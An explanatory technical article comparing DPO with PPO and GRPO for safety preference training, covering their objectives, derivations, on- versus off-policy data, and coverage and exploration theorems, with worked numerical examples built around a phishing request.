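# Off-policy and on-policy preference optimisation for safety training: DPO compared with PPO and GRPO

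## What are DPO, PPO and GRPO, and which of them learn from their own output?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are methods for adjusting a language model after its initial training so that it produces more of the responses people want. Developers use them to make models more helpful, better at reasoning, and safer. Here, safety training means teaching a model to decline requests for dangerous or abusive material while still answering other requests. In PPO and GRPO, which are reinforcement learning methods, the model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. DPO learns from a stored collection of compared responses, and in its standard form the model writes no responses during training.

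Suppose a user asks for an email that impersonates a bank to trick the reader into giving up a password. One response declines and offers to explain how to recognise such emails, while another provides the email. A labeller marks the refusal as better. The prompt, the two responses and the labeller's mark form a *preference pair*, in which the refusal is the chosen response and the email is the rejected one. Safety training by preference means collecting many such pairs and changing the model so that it favours responses like the chosen ones. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, observed that relative judgements like this are often easier to collect than expert-written examples.

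Real safety labels are more complicated, because a response can be safe but unhelpful, or helpful but harmful. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained models on SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels which response in each pair is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each one is safe. To get a single preferred response per pair, they chose the more helpful one when both were safe and the safer one otherwise. Under this rule, a curt refusal loses to a safe answer that helps, so the pairs somewhat discourage needless refusals.

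In reinforcement learning terms, the language model being trained is the *policy*, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A policy with weights $\theta$ gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) in turn. Sampling from the policy means letting the model write a response according to these probabilities, so the same prompt may produce a refusal in one sample and a phishing email in another. Preference training usually follows *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. Developers then freeze a copy of the SFT model as the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which the policy should stay close to during preference training.

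Safety training is often judged by two measures. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful or adversarial prompts that draw a harmful answer. If 12 of 100 such prompts produce harmful answers, such as usable phishing emails, the rate is 12 per cent. *Over-refusal* is refusing harmless requests, such as an office manager's request to know what a phishing email looks like. Neither measure is very informative alone, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but also refuses every harmless request.

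### The goal all three share

A preference pair records which of two responses won. Reinforcement learning needs a number for a single response, and a *reward model* supplies it. This is a separate model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one score, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, links scores to wins:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

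Equal scores mean an even chance of winning. A lead of 1 point gives the leader a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of 3 points gives it 95 per cent. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the probabilities. The derivation of DPO depends on this.

To fit the reward model, developers adjust it until the observed winners become as probable as possible. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, this comes to minimising

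$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, gives a single pass over the data as the most common practice, because further passes risk overfitting.

With a reward in hand, the goal of training is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

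averaged over prompts. In words: raise the average reward of the policy's own responses, less a charge for moving away from the reference policy. The *KL divergence* measures that movement. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the responses that the policy writes, so it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the policy puts weight on responses that the reference policy found unlikely. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for charging it: a reward model is accurate only near the kind of responses it learned from, and an unpenalised policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

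As a toy example, suppose the phishing prompt has only two possible responses, a refusal with reward 1 and the email with reward 0. The reference policy gives each half the time, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The reference policy itself scores 0.5. A policy that always refuses gets a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.5 × log 2, about 0.347, for moving away from the reference, so it scores 0.653 (logarithms throughout are natural). The best policy refuses 88 per cent of the time and scores 0.717, so even the optimum produces some harmful answers. Lowering $\beta$ makes them rarer. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the best policy refuses more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

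PPO, GRPO and DPO all build on this objective, though Lambert reports that many setups for training reasoning now switch off the KL penalty. The three methods differ in how they maximise the objective. Because text consists of discrete tokens, the average reward can't be differentiated through the sampled words in the ordinary way. PPO and GRPO estimate the direction of improvement from samples, while DPO uses algebra to remove the need for them.

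### PPO

In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes an influential early use of PPO on language models. The researchers trained GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), fitted a reward model, and then used PPO to optimise the fine-tuned model against that reward model.

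At the start of each PPO round, the current policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores each finished response. The training code then applies a KL penalty token by token. If the policy gave a token a higher probability than the reference policy would have, the reward for that token drops by $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the two probabilities. The reward model's score is added only at the last token, so the other tokens receive only this small adjustment.

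A raw reward is hard to learn from because a reward of 0.7 is good on a prompt where the policy usually gets 0.3, but poor on one where it usually gets 0.9. PPO therefore trains another network alongside the policy, the *value model*, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The *advantage* is the reward the response received minus the value model's prediction. In Lambert's example, a response receives a reward of 0.73. The value model predicts 0.45 at the first token and 0.71 at the fifth, so the first token has an advantage of 0.28 and the fifth has an advantage of 0.02. In practice, implementations usually smooth this estimate by combining prediction errors over several tokens.

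A positive advantage means that the update should make the token more likely, and a negative one that it should make it less likely. That leaves the size of the step. Because fresh samples are slow to produce, PPO can take several gradient steps on one batch before it samples again; Lambert gives one to four as common for this family of methods. After the first step, the policy is no longer quite the policy that wrote the responses. PPO keeps track of the change with a ratio,

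$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the batch. For each token with advantage $A$, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

Clipping keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ might be 0.2. The PPO loss is the negative of this quantity, averaged over tokens.

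If a token in a refusal has an advantage of +1, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, and earlier steps on the same batch have already raised the token's probability by 30 per cent, the ratio is 1.3. The unclipped term is then 1.3 and the clipped term is 1.2. The objective uses the smaller term, 1.2, which is a constant with no gradient, so the token's probability isn't pushed any higher. If the advantage is −1 and the ratio is still 1.3, the terms are −1.3 and −1.2. The smaller is now the unclipped term, −1.3, which has a gradient that lowers the probability. Clipping therefore stops an update from pushing a token's probability further in a direction it has already moved too far, but still allows an update that reverses the move.

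Schulman and colleagues chose the clip by experiment, comparing versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. With neither a clip nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, because one task went disastrously wrong. Clipping with $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best of the KL penalties they tried in place of the clip averaged 0.74. Their networks had two layers of 64 units each, so these figures don't carry over to language models, although the clip was adopted there too.

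PPO, as developers use it on language models, includes two comparisons that are easy to confuse. The clip compares the policy with itself a few steps earlier, and resets with every new batch. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference policy, which usually stays frozen for the whole run.

### GRPO

PPO's value model is typically about the size of the policy, and it has to learn a prediction for every token although only the last token carries a score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO, which removes the value model.

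In its place, GRPO has the policy answer the same prompt many times. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ responses, scores every one, and treats the group's mean as the expected reward:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\text{SD}}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's rewards and SD is their standard deviation.

Suppose the policy answers the phishing prompt four times, refusing twice and writing an email twice, and each refusal gets a reward of 1 and each email a reward of 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each refusal has an advantage of +1 and each email an advantage of −1. The update makes both refusals more likely and both emails less likely. The policy wrote all four responses just before the update, and the reward model scored them without a labeller comparing them.

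With only one refusal among the four, the mean reward falls to 0.25 and the advantages become +1.73 for the refusal and −0.58 for each email, so a rare success moves the policy more than a common one. Lambert describes how dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to prompts on which the responses nearly all succeed or nearly all fail. A variant, Dr. GRPO, omits this division. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes only the KL term to the update, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes.

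Every token in a response gets the same advantage, where PPO gives each token its own. The rest is close to PPO. GRPO maximises

$$\frac{c_1+c_2+\dots+c_G}{G} \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $c_i$ is PPO's clipped quantity averaged over the tokens of response $i$, with $A_i$ as the advantage of every token. The KL penalty now stands in the loss as a separate term, outside the reward, which keeps the advantages simple. In the *DeepSeekMath* run the researchers sampled 64 responses per question, set $\beta$ to 0.04, and made a single update after each round of sampling. With a single update the ratio is still exactly 1 when the gradient comes, so the clip had nothing to do in that run.

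PPO and GRPO don't need a reward based on preference pairs. The reward can also come from a rule that checks the answer to a maths problem or a classifier that flags harmful text. Sampling is separate from using a reward model, although PPO and GRPO usually involve both.

### DPO

DPO starts from the fact that the shared objective has an exact solution. Let $\ell_\pi(y) = \log\pi(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the log-ratio of a response, which records how far a policy $\pi$ has raised or lowered that response's probability compared with the reference policy. For a single prompt, a little rearrangement turns the quantity to maximise into

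$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - \beta\,\ell_\pi(y)\big] = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

with

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The second is a negative KL divergence, which reaches its maximum, zero, only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. It is the reference policy with the probability of each response multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The scaling factor $Z(x)$ is the *partition function*. In the toy case, with $\beta$ at 0.5, the refusal gets a weight of 0.5 × e², about 3.69, and the email a weight of 0.5. Dividing 3.69 by their sum, 4.19, gives the 88 per cent refusals from before.

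For a real model this formula is no use as it stands, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response that the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues ran it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

which expresses a reward through the policy that is optimal for it. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and is the same for every response to it, so it enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

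$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(y_c) - \beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(y_r)\big)$$

In the toy case, $\beta$ times the log-ratio is 0.283 for the refusal and −0.717 for the email. Both are below the true rewards of 1 and 0 by 0.717, which is $\beta\log Z$, so the difference between them is exactly 1, as it is for the true rewards.

What is left contains nothing but the probabilities that two models give to two known responses, and those are cheap to compute. Put the policy in training where the unknown optimal policy stood, fit it so that the observed labels become as probable as possible, and the result is the DPO loss:

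$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_{\pi_\theta}(y_c) - \beta\,\ell_{\pi_\theta}(y_r)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs. This is the reward model's loss from earlier, with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the score. DPO has no *separate* reward model, but as Lambert stresses, it is still fitting one, and the policy itself plays the part. Rafailov and colleagues also proved, under mild assumptions, that this restriction costs no generality: any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent in this form, differing only by a constant for each prompt. That is a statement about which rewards the formula can represent. Whether training on a limited set of pairs finds a good one is a different matter.

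At the first step the policy and the reference policy are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = log 2, or 0.693, for every pair. Suppose that training then doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the phishing email, with $\beta$ at 0.1. The quantity inside the sigmoid rises to 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2) = 0.139, and the loss falls only to 0.626. To bring the loss down to 0.1, the odds of the refusal against the email would have to grow about six-billion-fold. Cutting the probability of each token in a 200-token email by about 11 per cent would be enough, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. A small $\beta$ therefore lets a single pair move the policy far from its starting point.

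The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, w\,\nabla_\theta\big[\ell_{\pi_\theta}(y_c) - \ell_{\pi_\theta}(y_r)\big]$$

and a step against it pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down. The weight $w$ is the probability that the policy, read as a reward model, currently gives to the wrong winner. It is 0.5 at the start, rises towards 1 on pairs that the policy ranks the wrong way round, and has shrunk below 0.1 by the time the loss reaches 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate when they left this weight out. The loss itself involves only the two responses in the pair. Whatever happens to all the other responses that the model might give is a side effect.

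### Off-policy is not the same as offline

By default, PPO and GRPO are on-policy and DPO is off-policy. "Off-policy" is easy to confuse with "offline", and the difference matters for DPO.

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes on-policy learning from online learning. Learning is *on-policy* when the responses come from the current policy, and *off-policy* when they come from any other source, such as a person, another model, or an earlier version of the policy. *Offline* learning uses a dataset fixed before training starts, while *online* learning keeps collecting new data. Usage varies between papers. For example, *DeepSeekMath* uses "offline" specifically for samples from the initial SFT model.

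DPO is both offline and off-policy from the first step when the model being trained didn't write the responses in its data. Lambert gives the example of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, open models whose developers took the chosen responses from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected ones from a much smaller one, Qwen 3 0.6B.

In the original DPO paper, by contrast, Rafailov and colleagues have the reference policy write both responses, which labellers then compare. Training starts from that same reference policy, so the pairs are initially samples from the current policy and DPO starts out almost on-policy. The policy then changes during training while the dataset stays fixed. If the training works, the model rarely writes phishing emails any more, but the rejected responses still include the same phishing emails as before. Late in the run, the policy is learning from the outputs of a model it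 no longer resembles. Rafailov and colleagues add that, in practice, developers would rather reuse public datasets than gather new labels. When the model that wrote such a dataset is unavailable, they suggest first training a reference policy to imitate the chosen responses, which narrows the mismatch at the start.

PPO and GRPO aren't fully on-policy either. Each extra gradient step on a batch makes its samples more out of date, and large training systems often generate responses on some processors while others update the weights, so the responses come from older weights. Lambert describes these methods as on-policy in derivation but mostly slightly off-policy in practice. Offline DPO is much further off-policy. PPO's samples are usually a few updates old, and the ratio $\rho$ corrects for their age, whereas DPO's pairs get older throughout the run and its loss has no such correction, since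 the only other model in it is the reference policy.

DPO can also train on pairs generated during training. In *online DPO*, the current policy writes new responses at every step, and a reward model or another judge marks the better one. In *semi-online* or *iterative* DPO, the policy writes a fresh set at intervals. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO, PPO and GRPO, using the same reward model for all three. They sampled the DPO pairs from the policy itself, so their DPO runs used both a reward model and the policy's own responses, neither of which standard DPO requires.

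"On-policy" describes only the responses, and the reward model that scores them may be out of date. It usually learns from pairs that an earlier model wrote, then has to score new responses as the policy changes. *DeepSeekMath* tries one remedy, an iterative form of GRPO that keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's recent samples mixed with 10 per cent of older data.

### Three differences at once

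*DeepSeekMath* describes SFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO as versions of the same weight update, which multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by a coefficient. The methods differ in where the response comes from, what supplies the reward signal, and how the algorithm turns that signal into the coefficient. For SFT the coefficient is always 1, so the model learns to imitate every training response. For PPO and GRPO it is essentially the advantage, which can be positive or negative. For DPO it is positive for the chosen response and equally negative for the rejected one, and its size depends on how badly the policy currently ranks the pair.

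A typical experiment comparing DPO with PPO changes the source of the responses, the use of a reward model and the loss all at once. DPO trains on stored pairs with a pairwise loss and no separate reward model, whereas PPO trains on fresh samples with a reward model and a clipped loss. If the PPO model turns out safer, the result alone can't show which change was responsible. An experiment like that of Bhaskar and colleagues holds the reward model fixed and draws the responses from the policy in every case, so the remaining difference lies mainly in the loss. Comparing offline DPO with DPO on fresh samples keeps the loss and varies the source of the responses, though it often adds a reward model as well, because the new pairs have to be labelled.

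| Method | Source of the responses | Separate reward model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, standard | Stored pairs from other models, people or an earlier version of the policy | None during training | Pairwise: widens the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses |
| Online DPO | Pairs that the current policy has just written | Often, to mark the better response; another judge can do it | Same as standard DPO |
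| PPO | Fresh samples from the policy, sometimes reused for a few steps | Yes, or a rule that gives a score | Clipped ratio times an advantage from a value model, with the KL penalty inside the reward |
| GRPO | Groups of fresh samples for each prompt, sometimes reused for a few steps | Yes, or a rule that gives a score | Clipped ratio times an advantage from the group's mean and spread, with the KL penalty as a separate term |

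## Why should it matter that DPO never samples from the model it trains?

Offline DPO computes its loss from stored pairs, whereas users receive whatever the trained model writes. *Exploration* means trying responses that the existing data do not contain and learning from how they score. PPO and GRPO do some of this as a matter of course, and offline DPO does none. The argument that this puts DPO at a disadvantage goes as follows:

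1. For each prompt, the DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the stored responses.
2. A policy can therefore fit every pair and still often give a bad response that appears in none of them.
3. If training samples from the policy, a bad response turns up once the policy gives it often, and a low score or a KL penalty then makes it rarer.
4. So when the data leave out responses that the policy might give, training on the policy's own samples should produce a better policy than offline DPO.

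The loss formula clearly involves only stored responses. Researchers disagree about whether real training ends up at such a bad policy, and whether sampling is what prevents it.

### A bad policy that fits the data

Xu and colleagues showed that such policies exist, using a single prompt with three possible responses. The reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ half the time each and never gives $y_3$. The dataset is one pair, in which $y_1$ beat $y_2$. If the trained policy gives $y_1$ with probability $a$ and $y_2$ with probability $b$, the equal reference probabilities cancel and the DPO loss is

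$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{a}{0.5}-\beta\log\frac{b}{0.5}\Big)=\log\Big(1+\Big(\frac{b}{a}\Big)^{\beta}\Big)$$

The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a > 0$. The policy (1, 0, 0), which always gives $y_1$, therefore has zero loss, but so does (0.1, 0, 0.9), which gives $y_3$ 90% of the time.

KL-regularised PPO excludes the second policy. The optimal policy only reweights the reference policy's probabilities, so a probability of zero stays zero for any finite reward. Giving $y_3$ any probability would incur an infinite KL penalty.

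Let $y_1$ be a refusal, $y_2$ a phishing email, and $y_3$ a text message that runs the same scam but that no labeller has compared with any other response. Suppose a policy never writes the email, refuses one time in ten and otherwise writes the text message. It fits the safety data perfectly, but its attack success rate on this prompt is 90 per cent.

Xu and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 generalises the example. When PPO optimises a policy against a reward model fitted to a dataset, the resulting policy also minimises the DPO loss on that dataset. The three responses show that the converse is false, so PPO's solutions are a proper subset of DPO's. The proof uses the correspondence between rewards and policies from DPO's derivation. Any reward model that fits the pairs as well as possible has an optimal policy, and that policy's DPO loss equals the reward model's loss. Therefore, if PPO can exploit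 a flaw in the reward model, DPO has a solution with the same flaw, and doing without a reward model does not avoid the problem.

The theorem describes which policies minimise the loss, but not which of them gradient descent will reach from a sensible starting point. This is its main weakness as an argument against using DPO. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still concludes from the counterexample that developers should not use DPO when the dataset covers the possible answers poorly.

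Some evidence suggests that DPO does shift probability towards responses missing from its training data. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, using only a few pairs per prompt. DPO raised the probability of one missing response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some missing responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses in language models during DPO and found that it fell steadily, so the total probability of other responses must have risen.

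Where that probability goes matters a lot for safety. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) sampled 500 responses from a small Qwen model and built a preference dataset from five correct and five incorrect ones. It deliberately left out the model's most likely response, which was not a preferred one. DPO raised the probability of the correct responses, as intended, but also raised that of the omitted response. If a model's most likely answer to a dangerous request is harmful and the pairs happen to omit it, DPO could make that answer more common in the same way.

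*Rethinking DPO* attributes the drop in probability partly to the DPO formula and partly to offline data. A modified loss function, BDPO, kept the combined probability of the two stored responses high. This somewhat weakens the exploration argument, because it suggests that a different loss function could fix part of the problem without sampling.

### Song's coverage theorems

Xu and colleagues' example rests on two rather extreme assumptions: that DPO's implicit reward can be arbitrarily wrong, and that $y_1$ always beats $y_2$, which under the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) drops both assumptions and still finds a separation between DPO and online reinforcement learning.

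Their analysis rests on *coverage*, which is how far the training data include the responses that a policy might give. They assume that the reference policy wrote the pairs, so they can measure coverage by comparing a policy's probabilities with the reference policy's. *Global coverage* holds if there is a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}\qquad\text{for every policy }\pi$$

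"Every policy" includes policies that always write the same response, so this condition requires the reference policy to give every possible response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. *Local coverage* is a much weaker condition. It bounds the same ratio by $C_k$, but only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $k$.

Song and colleagues then generously assume that DPO's implicit reward is nearly right on the reference policy's responses, with an average squared error of at most $\epsilon$. Their Proposition 4.1 shows that, if global coverage fails, some policy satisfies this assumption but still scores minus infinity on the objective that DPO is supposed to maximise.

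The proof again uses three responses, of which the reference policy gives only $y_1$ and $y_2$. Lowering the optimal policy's implicit reward for both by $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ leaves the difference between the two rewards unchanged, so the policy predicts the labels exactly as well as before. But the probability of each response is multiplied by $e^{-\sqrt{\epsilon}/\beta}$, and the rest of the probability must go to $y_3$. With $\epsilon$ at 0.01 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the factor is $e^{-1}$, so 63 per cent of the policy's responses are $y_3$. Because the reference policy never gives $y_3$, the KL divergence is infinite.

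With global coverage, DPO is guaranteed to fall short of the best possible score by at most a constant times $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\epsilon}$ (Song and colleagues, Theorem 4.1).

Online reinforcement learning needs only local coverage, provided that the reward model's scores never exceed some bound $R'$ in size. The reason is that a bounded reward limits how far the optimal policy can move. The log-ratio of each response is $\hat r(x,y)/\beta-\log Z(x)$, where $\hat r$ is the learned reward, and by Jensen's inequality $\log Z(x)$ is at least the average of $\hat r/\beta$ over the reference policy's responses. So

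$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r]}{\beta}\;\le\;\frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

Theorem 4.2 then bounds the shortfall by a constant times $C_k\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $k=2R'/\beta$ and $\epsilon$ is now the reward model's error. Since $C_k$ can't exceed $C_{\text{glo}}$, this guarantee is never worse than DPO's and may be far better.

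The bound may also be of little practical use because it can be very large. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, $k$ is 20. Song and colleagues note that the ratio for a response can be as large as $e^{k/\pi(y\mid x)}$, which is $e^{40}$ for a response that the policy gives half the time. The bound is still finite, unlike the worst case for DPO.

### Measuring the KL divergence takes samples

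DPO can drift infinitely far from the reference policy even though its derivation starts from an objective with a KL penalty. That penalty averages the log-ratio over the policy's own responses, so estimating it requires samples from the policy. The DPO loss contains the same log-ratio but evaluates it only at the two stored responses, so it regularises the policy only there. In Xu and colleagues' example, the infinite drift comes from $y_3$, whose log-ratio appears nowhere in the loss. A single sample from the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) would be $y_3$ with probability 0.9, which would reveal the problem.

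That sample would not need a label, since the log-ratio depends only on the two models' probabilities. Song and colleagues' hybrid method, HyPO, adds a KL penalty on such unlabelled samples to the ordinary DPO loss.

Sampling can keep the policy near the reference policy. It can also be used for exploration, which means finding new responses and learning how good they are. Song and colleagues' theorems are mostly about the first use. In their account of online training, the reward model is trained on the same fixed pairs as DPO, with no new preference labels.

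*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a fixed dataset is enough to get close to the best policy, with no new labels, if the data cover the reference policy's responses. The method is to fit a bounded reward model to the data and then take the policy that is exactly optimal for it. In practice, finding that policy for a language model usually means sampling from the model. The number of pairs in the guarantee also grows with $e^{2/\beta}$, which is about 500 million at a $\beta$ of 0.1, before any other factor is included.

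Online reinforcement learning gets its guarantee from a separate, bounded reward model together with a KL penalty on the policy's samples. DPO differs in both respects, so the theory doesn't isolate sampling as the cause of the difference.

### Replies on DPO's behalf

One reply is that real language models give no response a probability of exactly zero. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) excludes Xu's bad policy by convention, setting the DPO loss to infinity for any policy that gives a response the reference policy never gives. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) notes that DPO and reward-model training have the same solutions if optimisation is exact and the only policies allowed are those that some bounded reward could produce from the reference policy.

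The reply removes the infinities but leaves the underlying problem. If each token in a 200-token response had a probability of 1/2, the whole response would have a probability of about $6\times10^{-61}$. $C_{\text{glo}}$ would then have to exceed $10^{60}$, making any bound that includes it as a factor too loose to guarantee anything.

Song and colleagues also give an example without zeros. Suppose the reference policy generates a response once in 10,000 times, and DPO's implicit reward is too high by 10 on this response but right everywhere else. The average squared error is only 0.01 because the response is so rare. But with $\beta$ at 0.1, the policy multiplies the response's probability by an extra factor of $e^{100}$ before rescaling, so it generates practically nothing else. A dataset of a few thousand pairs may well not contain this response.

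A better defence of DPO is that language models generalise, so two stored responses can teach a model something about a third. Song and colleagues illustrate this with responses described by two features: $y_1$ is (1, 0), $y_2$ is (½, ½) and $y_3$ is (0, 1). The reference policy gives each a third of the time, and the data compare only $y_1$ and $y_2$. Let the reward be 1 times the first feature plus 10 times the second, so that the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints these weights the other way round, which would make $y_1$ the best response, but the example only works if $y_3$ is best.) The model learns from the pairs that swapping the first feature for the second is an improvement. The same swap leads from $y_2$ to $y_3$, so DPO correctly favours $y_3$. With $\beta$ at 1, the optimal policy gives $y_3$ about 99 per cent of the time, and $y_2$ falls to about 1 per cent even though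 it usually won its comparisons.

A fall in the probability of the chosen response is not always a bad sign. In a simulation with 100 responses and 16 shared features, Song and colleagues found that DPO and online reinforcement learning both made the best response more likely, although it was missing from the data, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely. In a second version, with 500 responses and no shared features, training on one response gave the model no information about the others. DPO still raised the average probability of the missing responses, but it had no basis for favouring the good ones.

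Whether DPO shifts probability towards good or bad responses thus depends on which responses the model treats as similar. If it represents a phishing email and a phishing text message similarly, training it against the email should also make the text message less likely. If it has mainly learned to avoid the format of an email, the text message may become more likely. The theorems don't determine which case is closer to the truth for a given model and dataset.

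Defenders of DPO can also question the assumption that the reward model's scores are bounded. Song and colleagues concede that without it their counterexample works against PPO too, because if the learned reward of $y_3$ grows without limit, the policy will give only $y_3$. They answer that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, whereas nothing similar limits DPO's implicit reward. That seems a fair description of practice, but a bounded reward can still be wrong. Suppose the reference policy gives a particular response once in 10,000 times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1 and everything else 0. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal policy gives that response 69 per cent of the time. Bounding the reward also limits the policy's drift from the reference less as $\beta$ shrinks, and not at all in the reasoning setups that switch off the KL penalty.

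### Passive and deliberate exploration

Sampling from the policy during training may still not produce many new kinds of response. Xie and colleagues call ordinary on-policy sampling *passive exploration*, because it yields responses the policy was already likely to generate and does nothing to encourage different ones. Their Proposition 2.1 shows how this can fail.

The setting has only two responses, and the reference policy very rarely gives the better one. Online DPO draws two responses from the current policy in each round, gets a label and retrains. If both draws are the worse response, the label carries no information. Xie and colleagues prove that for any $\beta$ below about 0.087 there is a reference policy with which, for up to

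$$T=\tfrac12\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds, every policy that online DPO produces may remain at least 1/8 short of the best achievable score. The probability of this failure stays above a fixed level however small $\beta$ is. At a $\beta$ of 0.05 the formula gives only 6 rounds, but at 0.01 it gives about 134,000. Both values lie within the range of 0.01 to 0.1 that Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, describe as typical.

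PPO fails here as well. Xie and colleagues stress that this problem is different from DPO's lack of on-policy samples, because methods that do sample from the policy still have it. A familiar example is a GRPO group in which every response is equally bad, so the policy learns nothing from it.

*Deliberate exploration* encourages the policy to try unfamiliar responses. Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, draws one response of each pair from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. It adds one term to the online DPO loss, $\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i)$, where the $\tilde y_i$ are the responses drawn from the reference policy and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Minimising this term makes those familiar responses less likely, which shifts probability towards others. The number of samples XPO needs depends on how well the best possible dataset could cover the policies under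 consideration, without the factor that grows exponentially in $1/\beta$. In the two-response case, a dataset with an even mix of both responses would provide good coverage, even though the reference policy doesn't.

The experiments are less impressive than the theorem. Xie and colleagues ran three rounds of training on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with and without the bonus. The model trained with the bonus scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of chat quality, while the model trained without it scored 27.3 and 24.9. They warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can change such win rates by 3 to 4 points, which is more than either difference.

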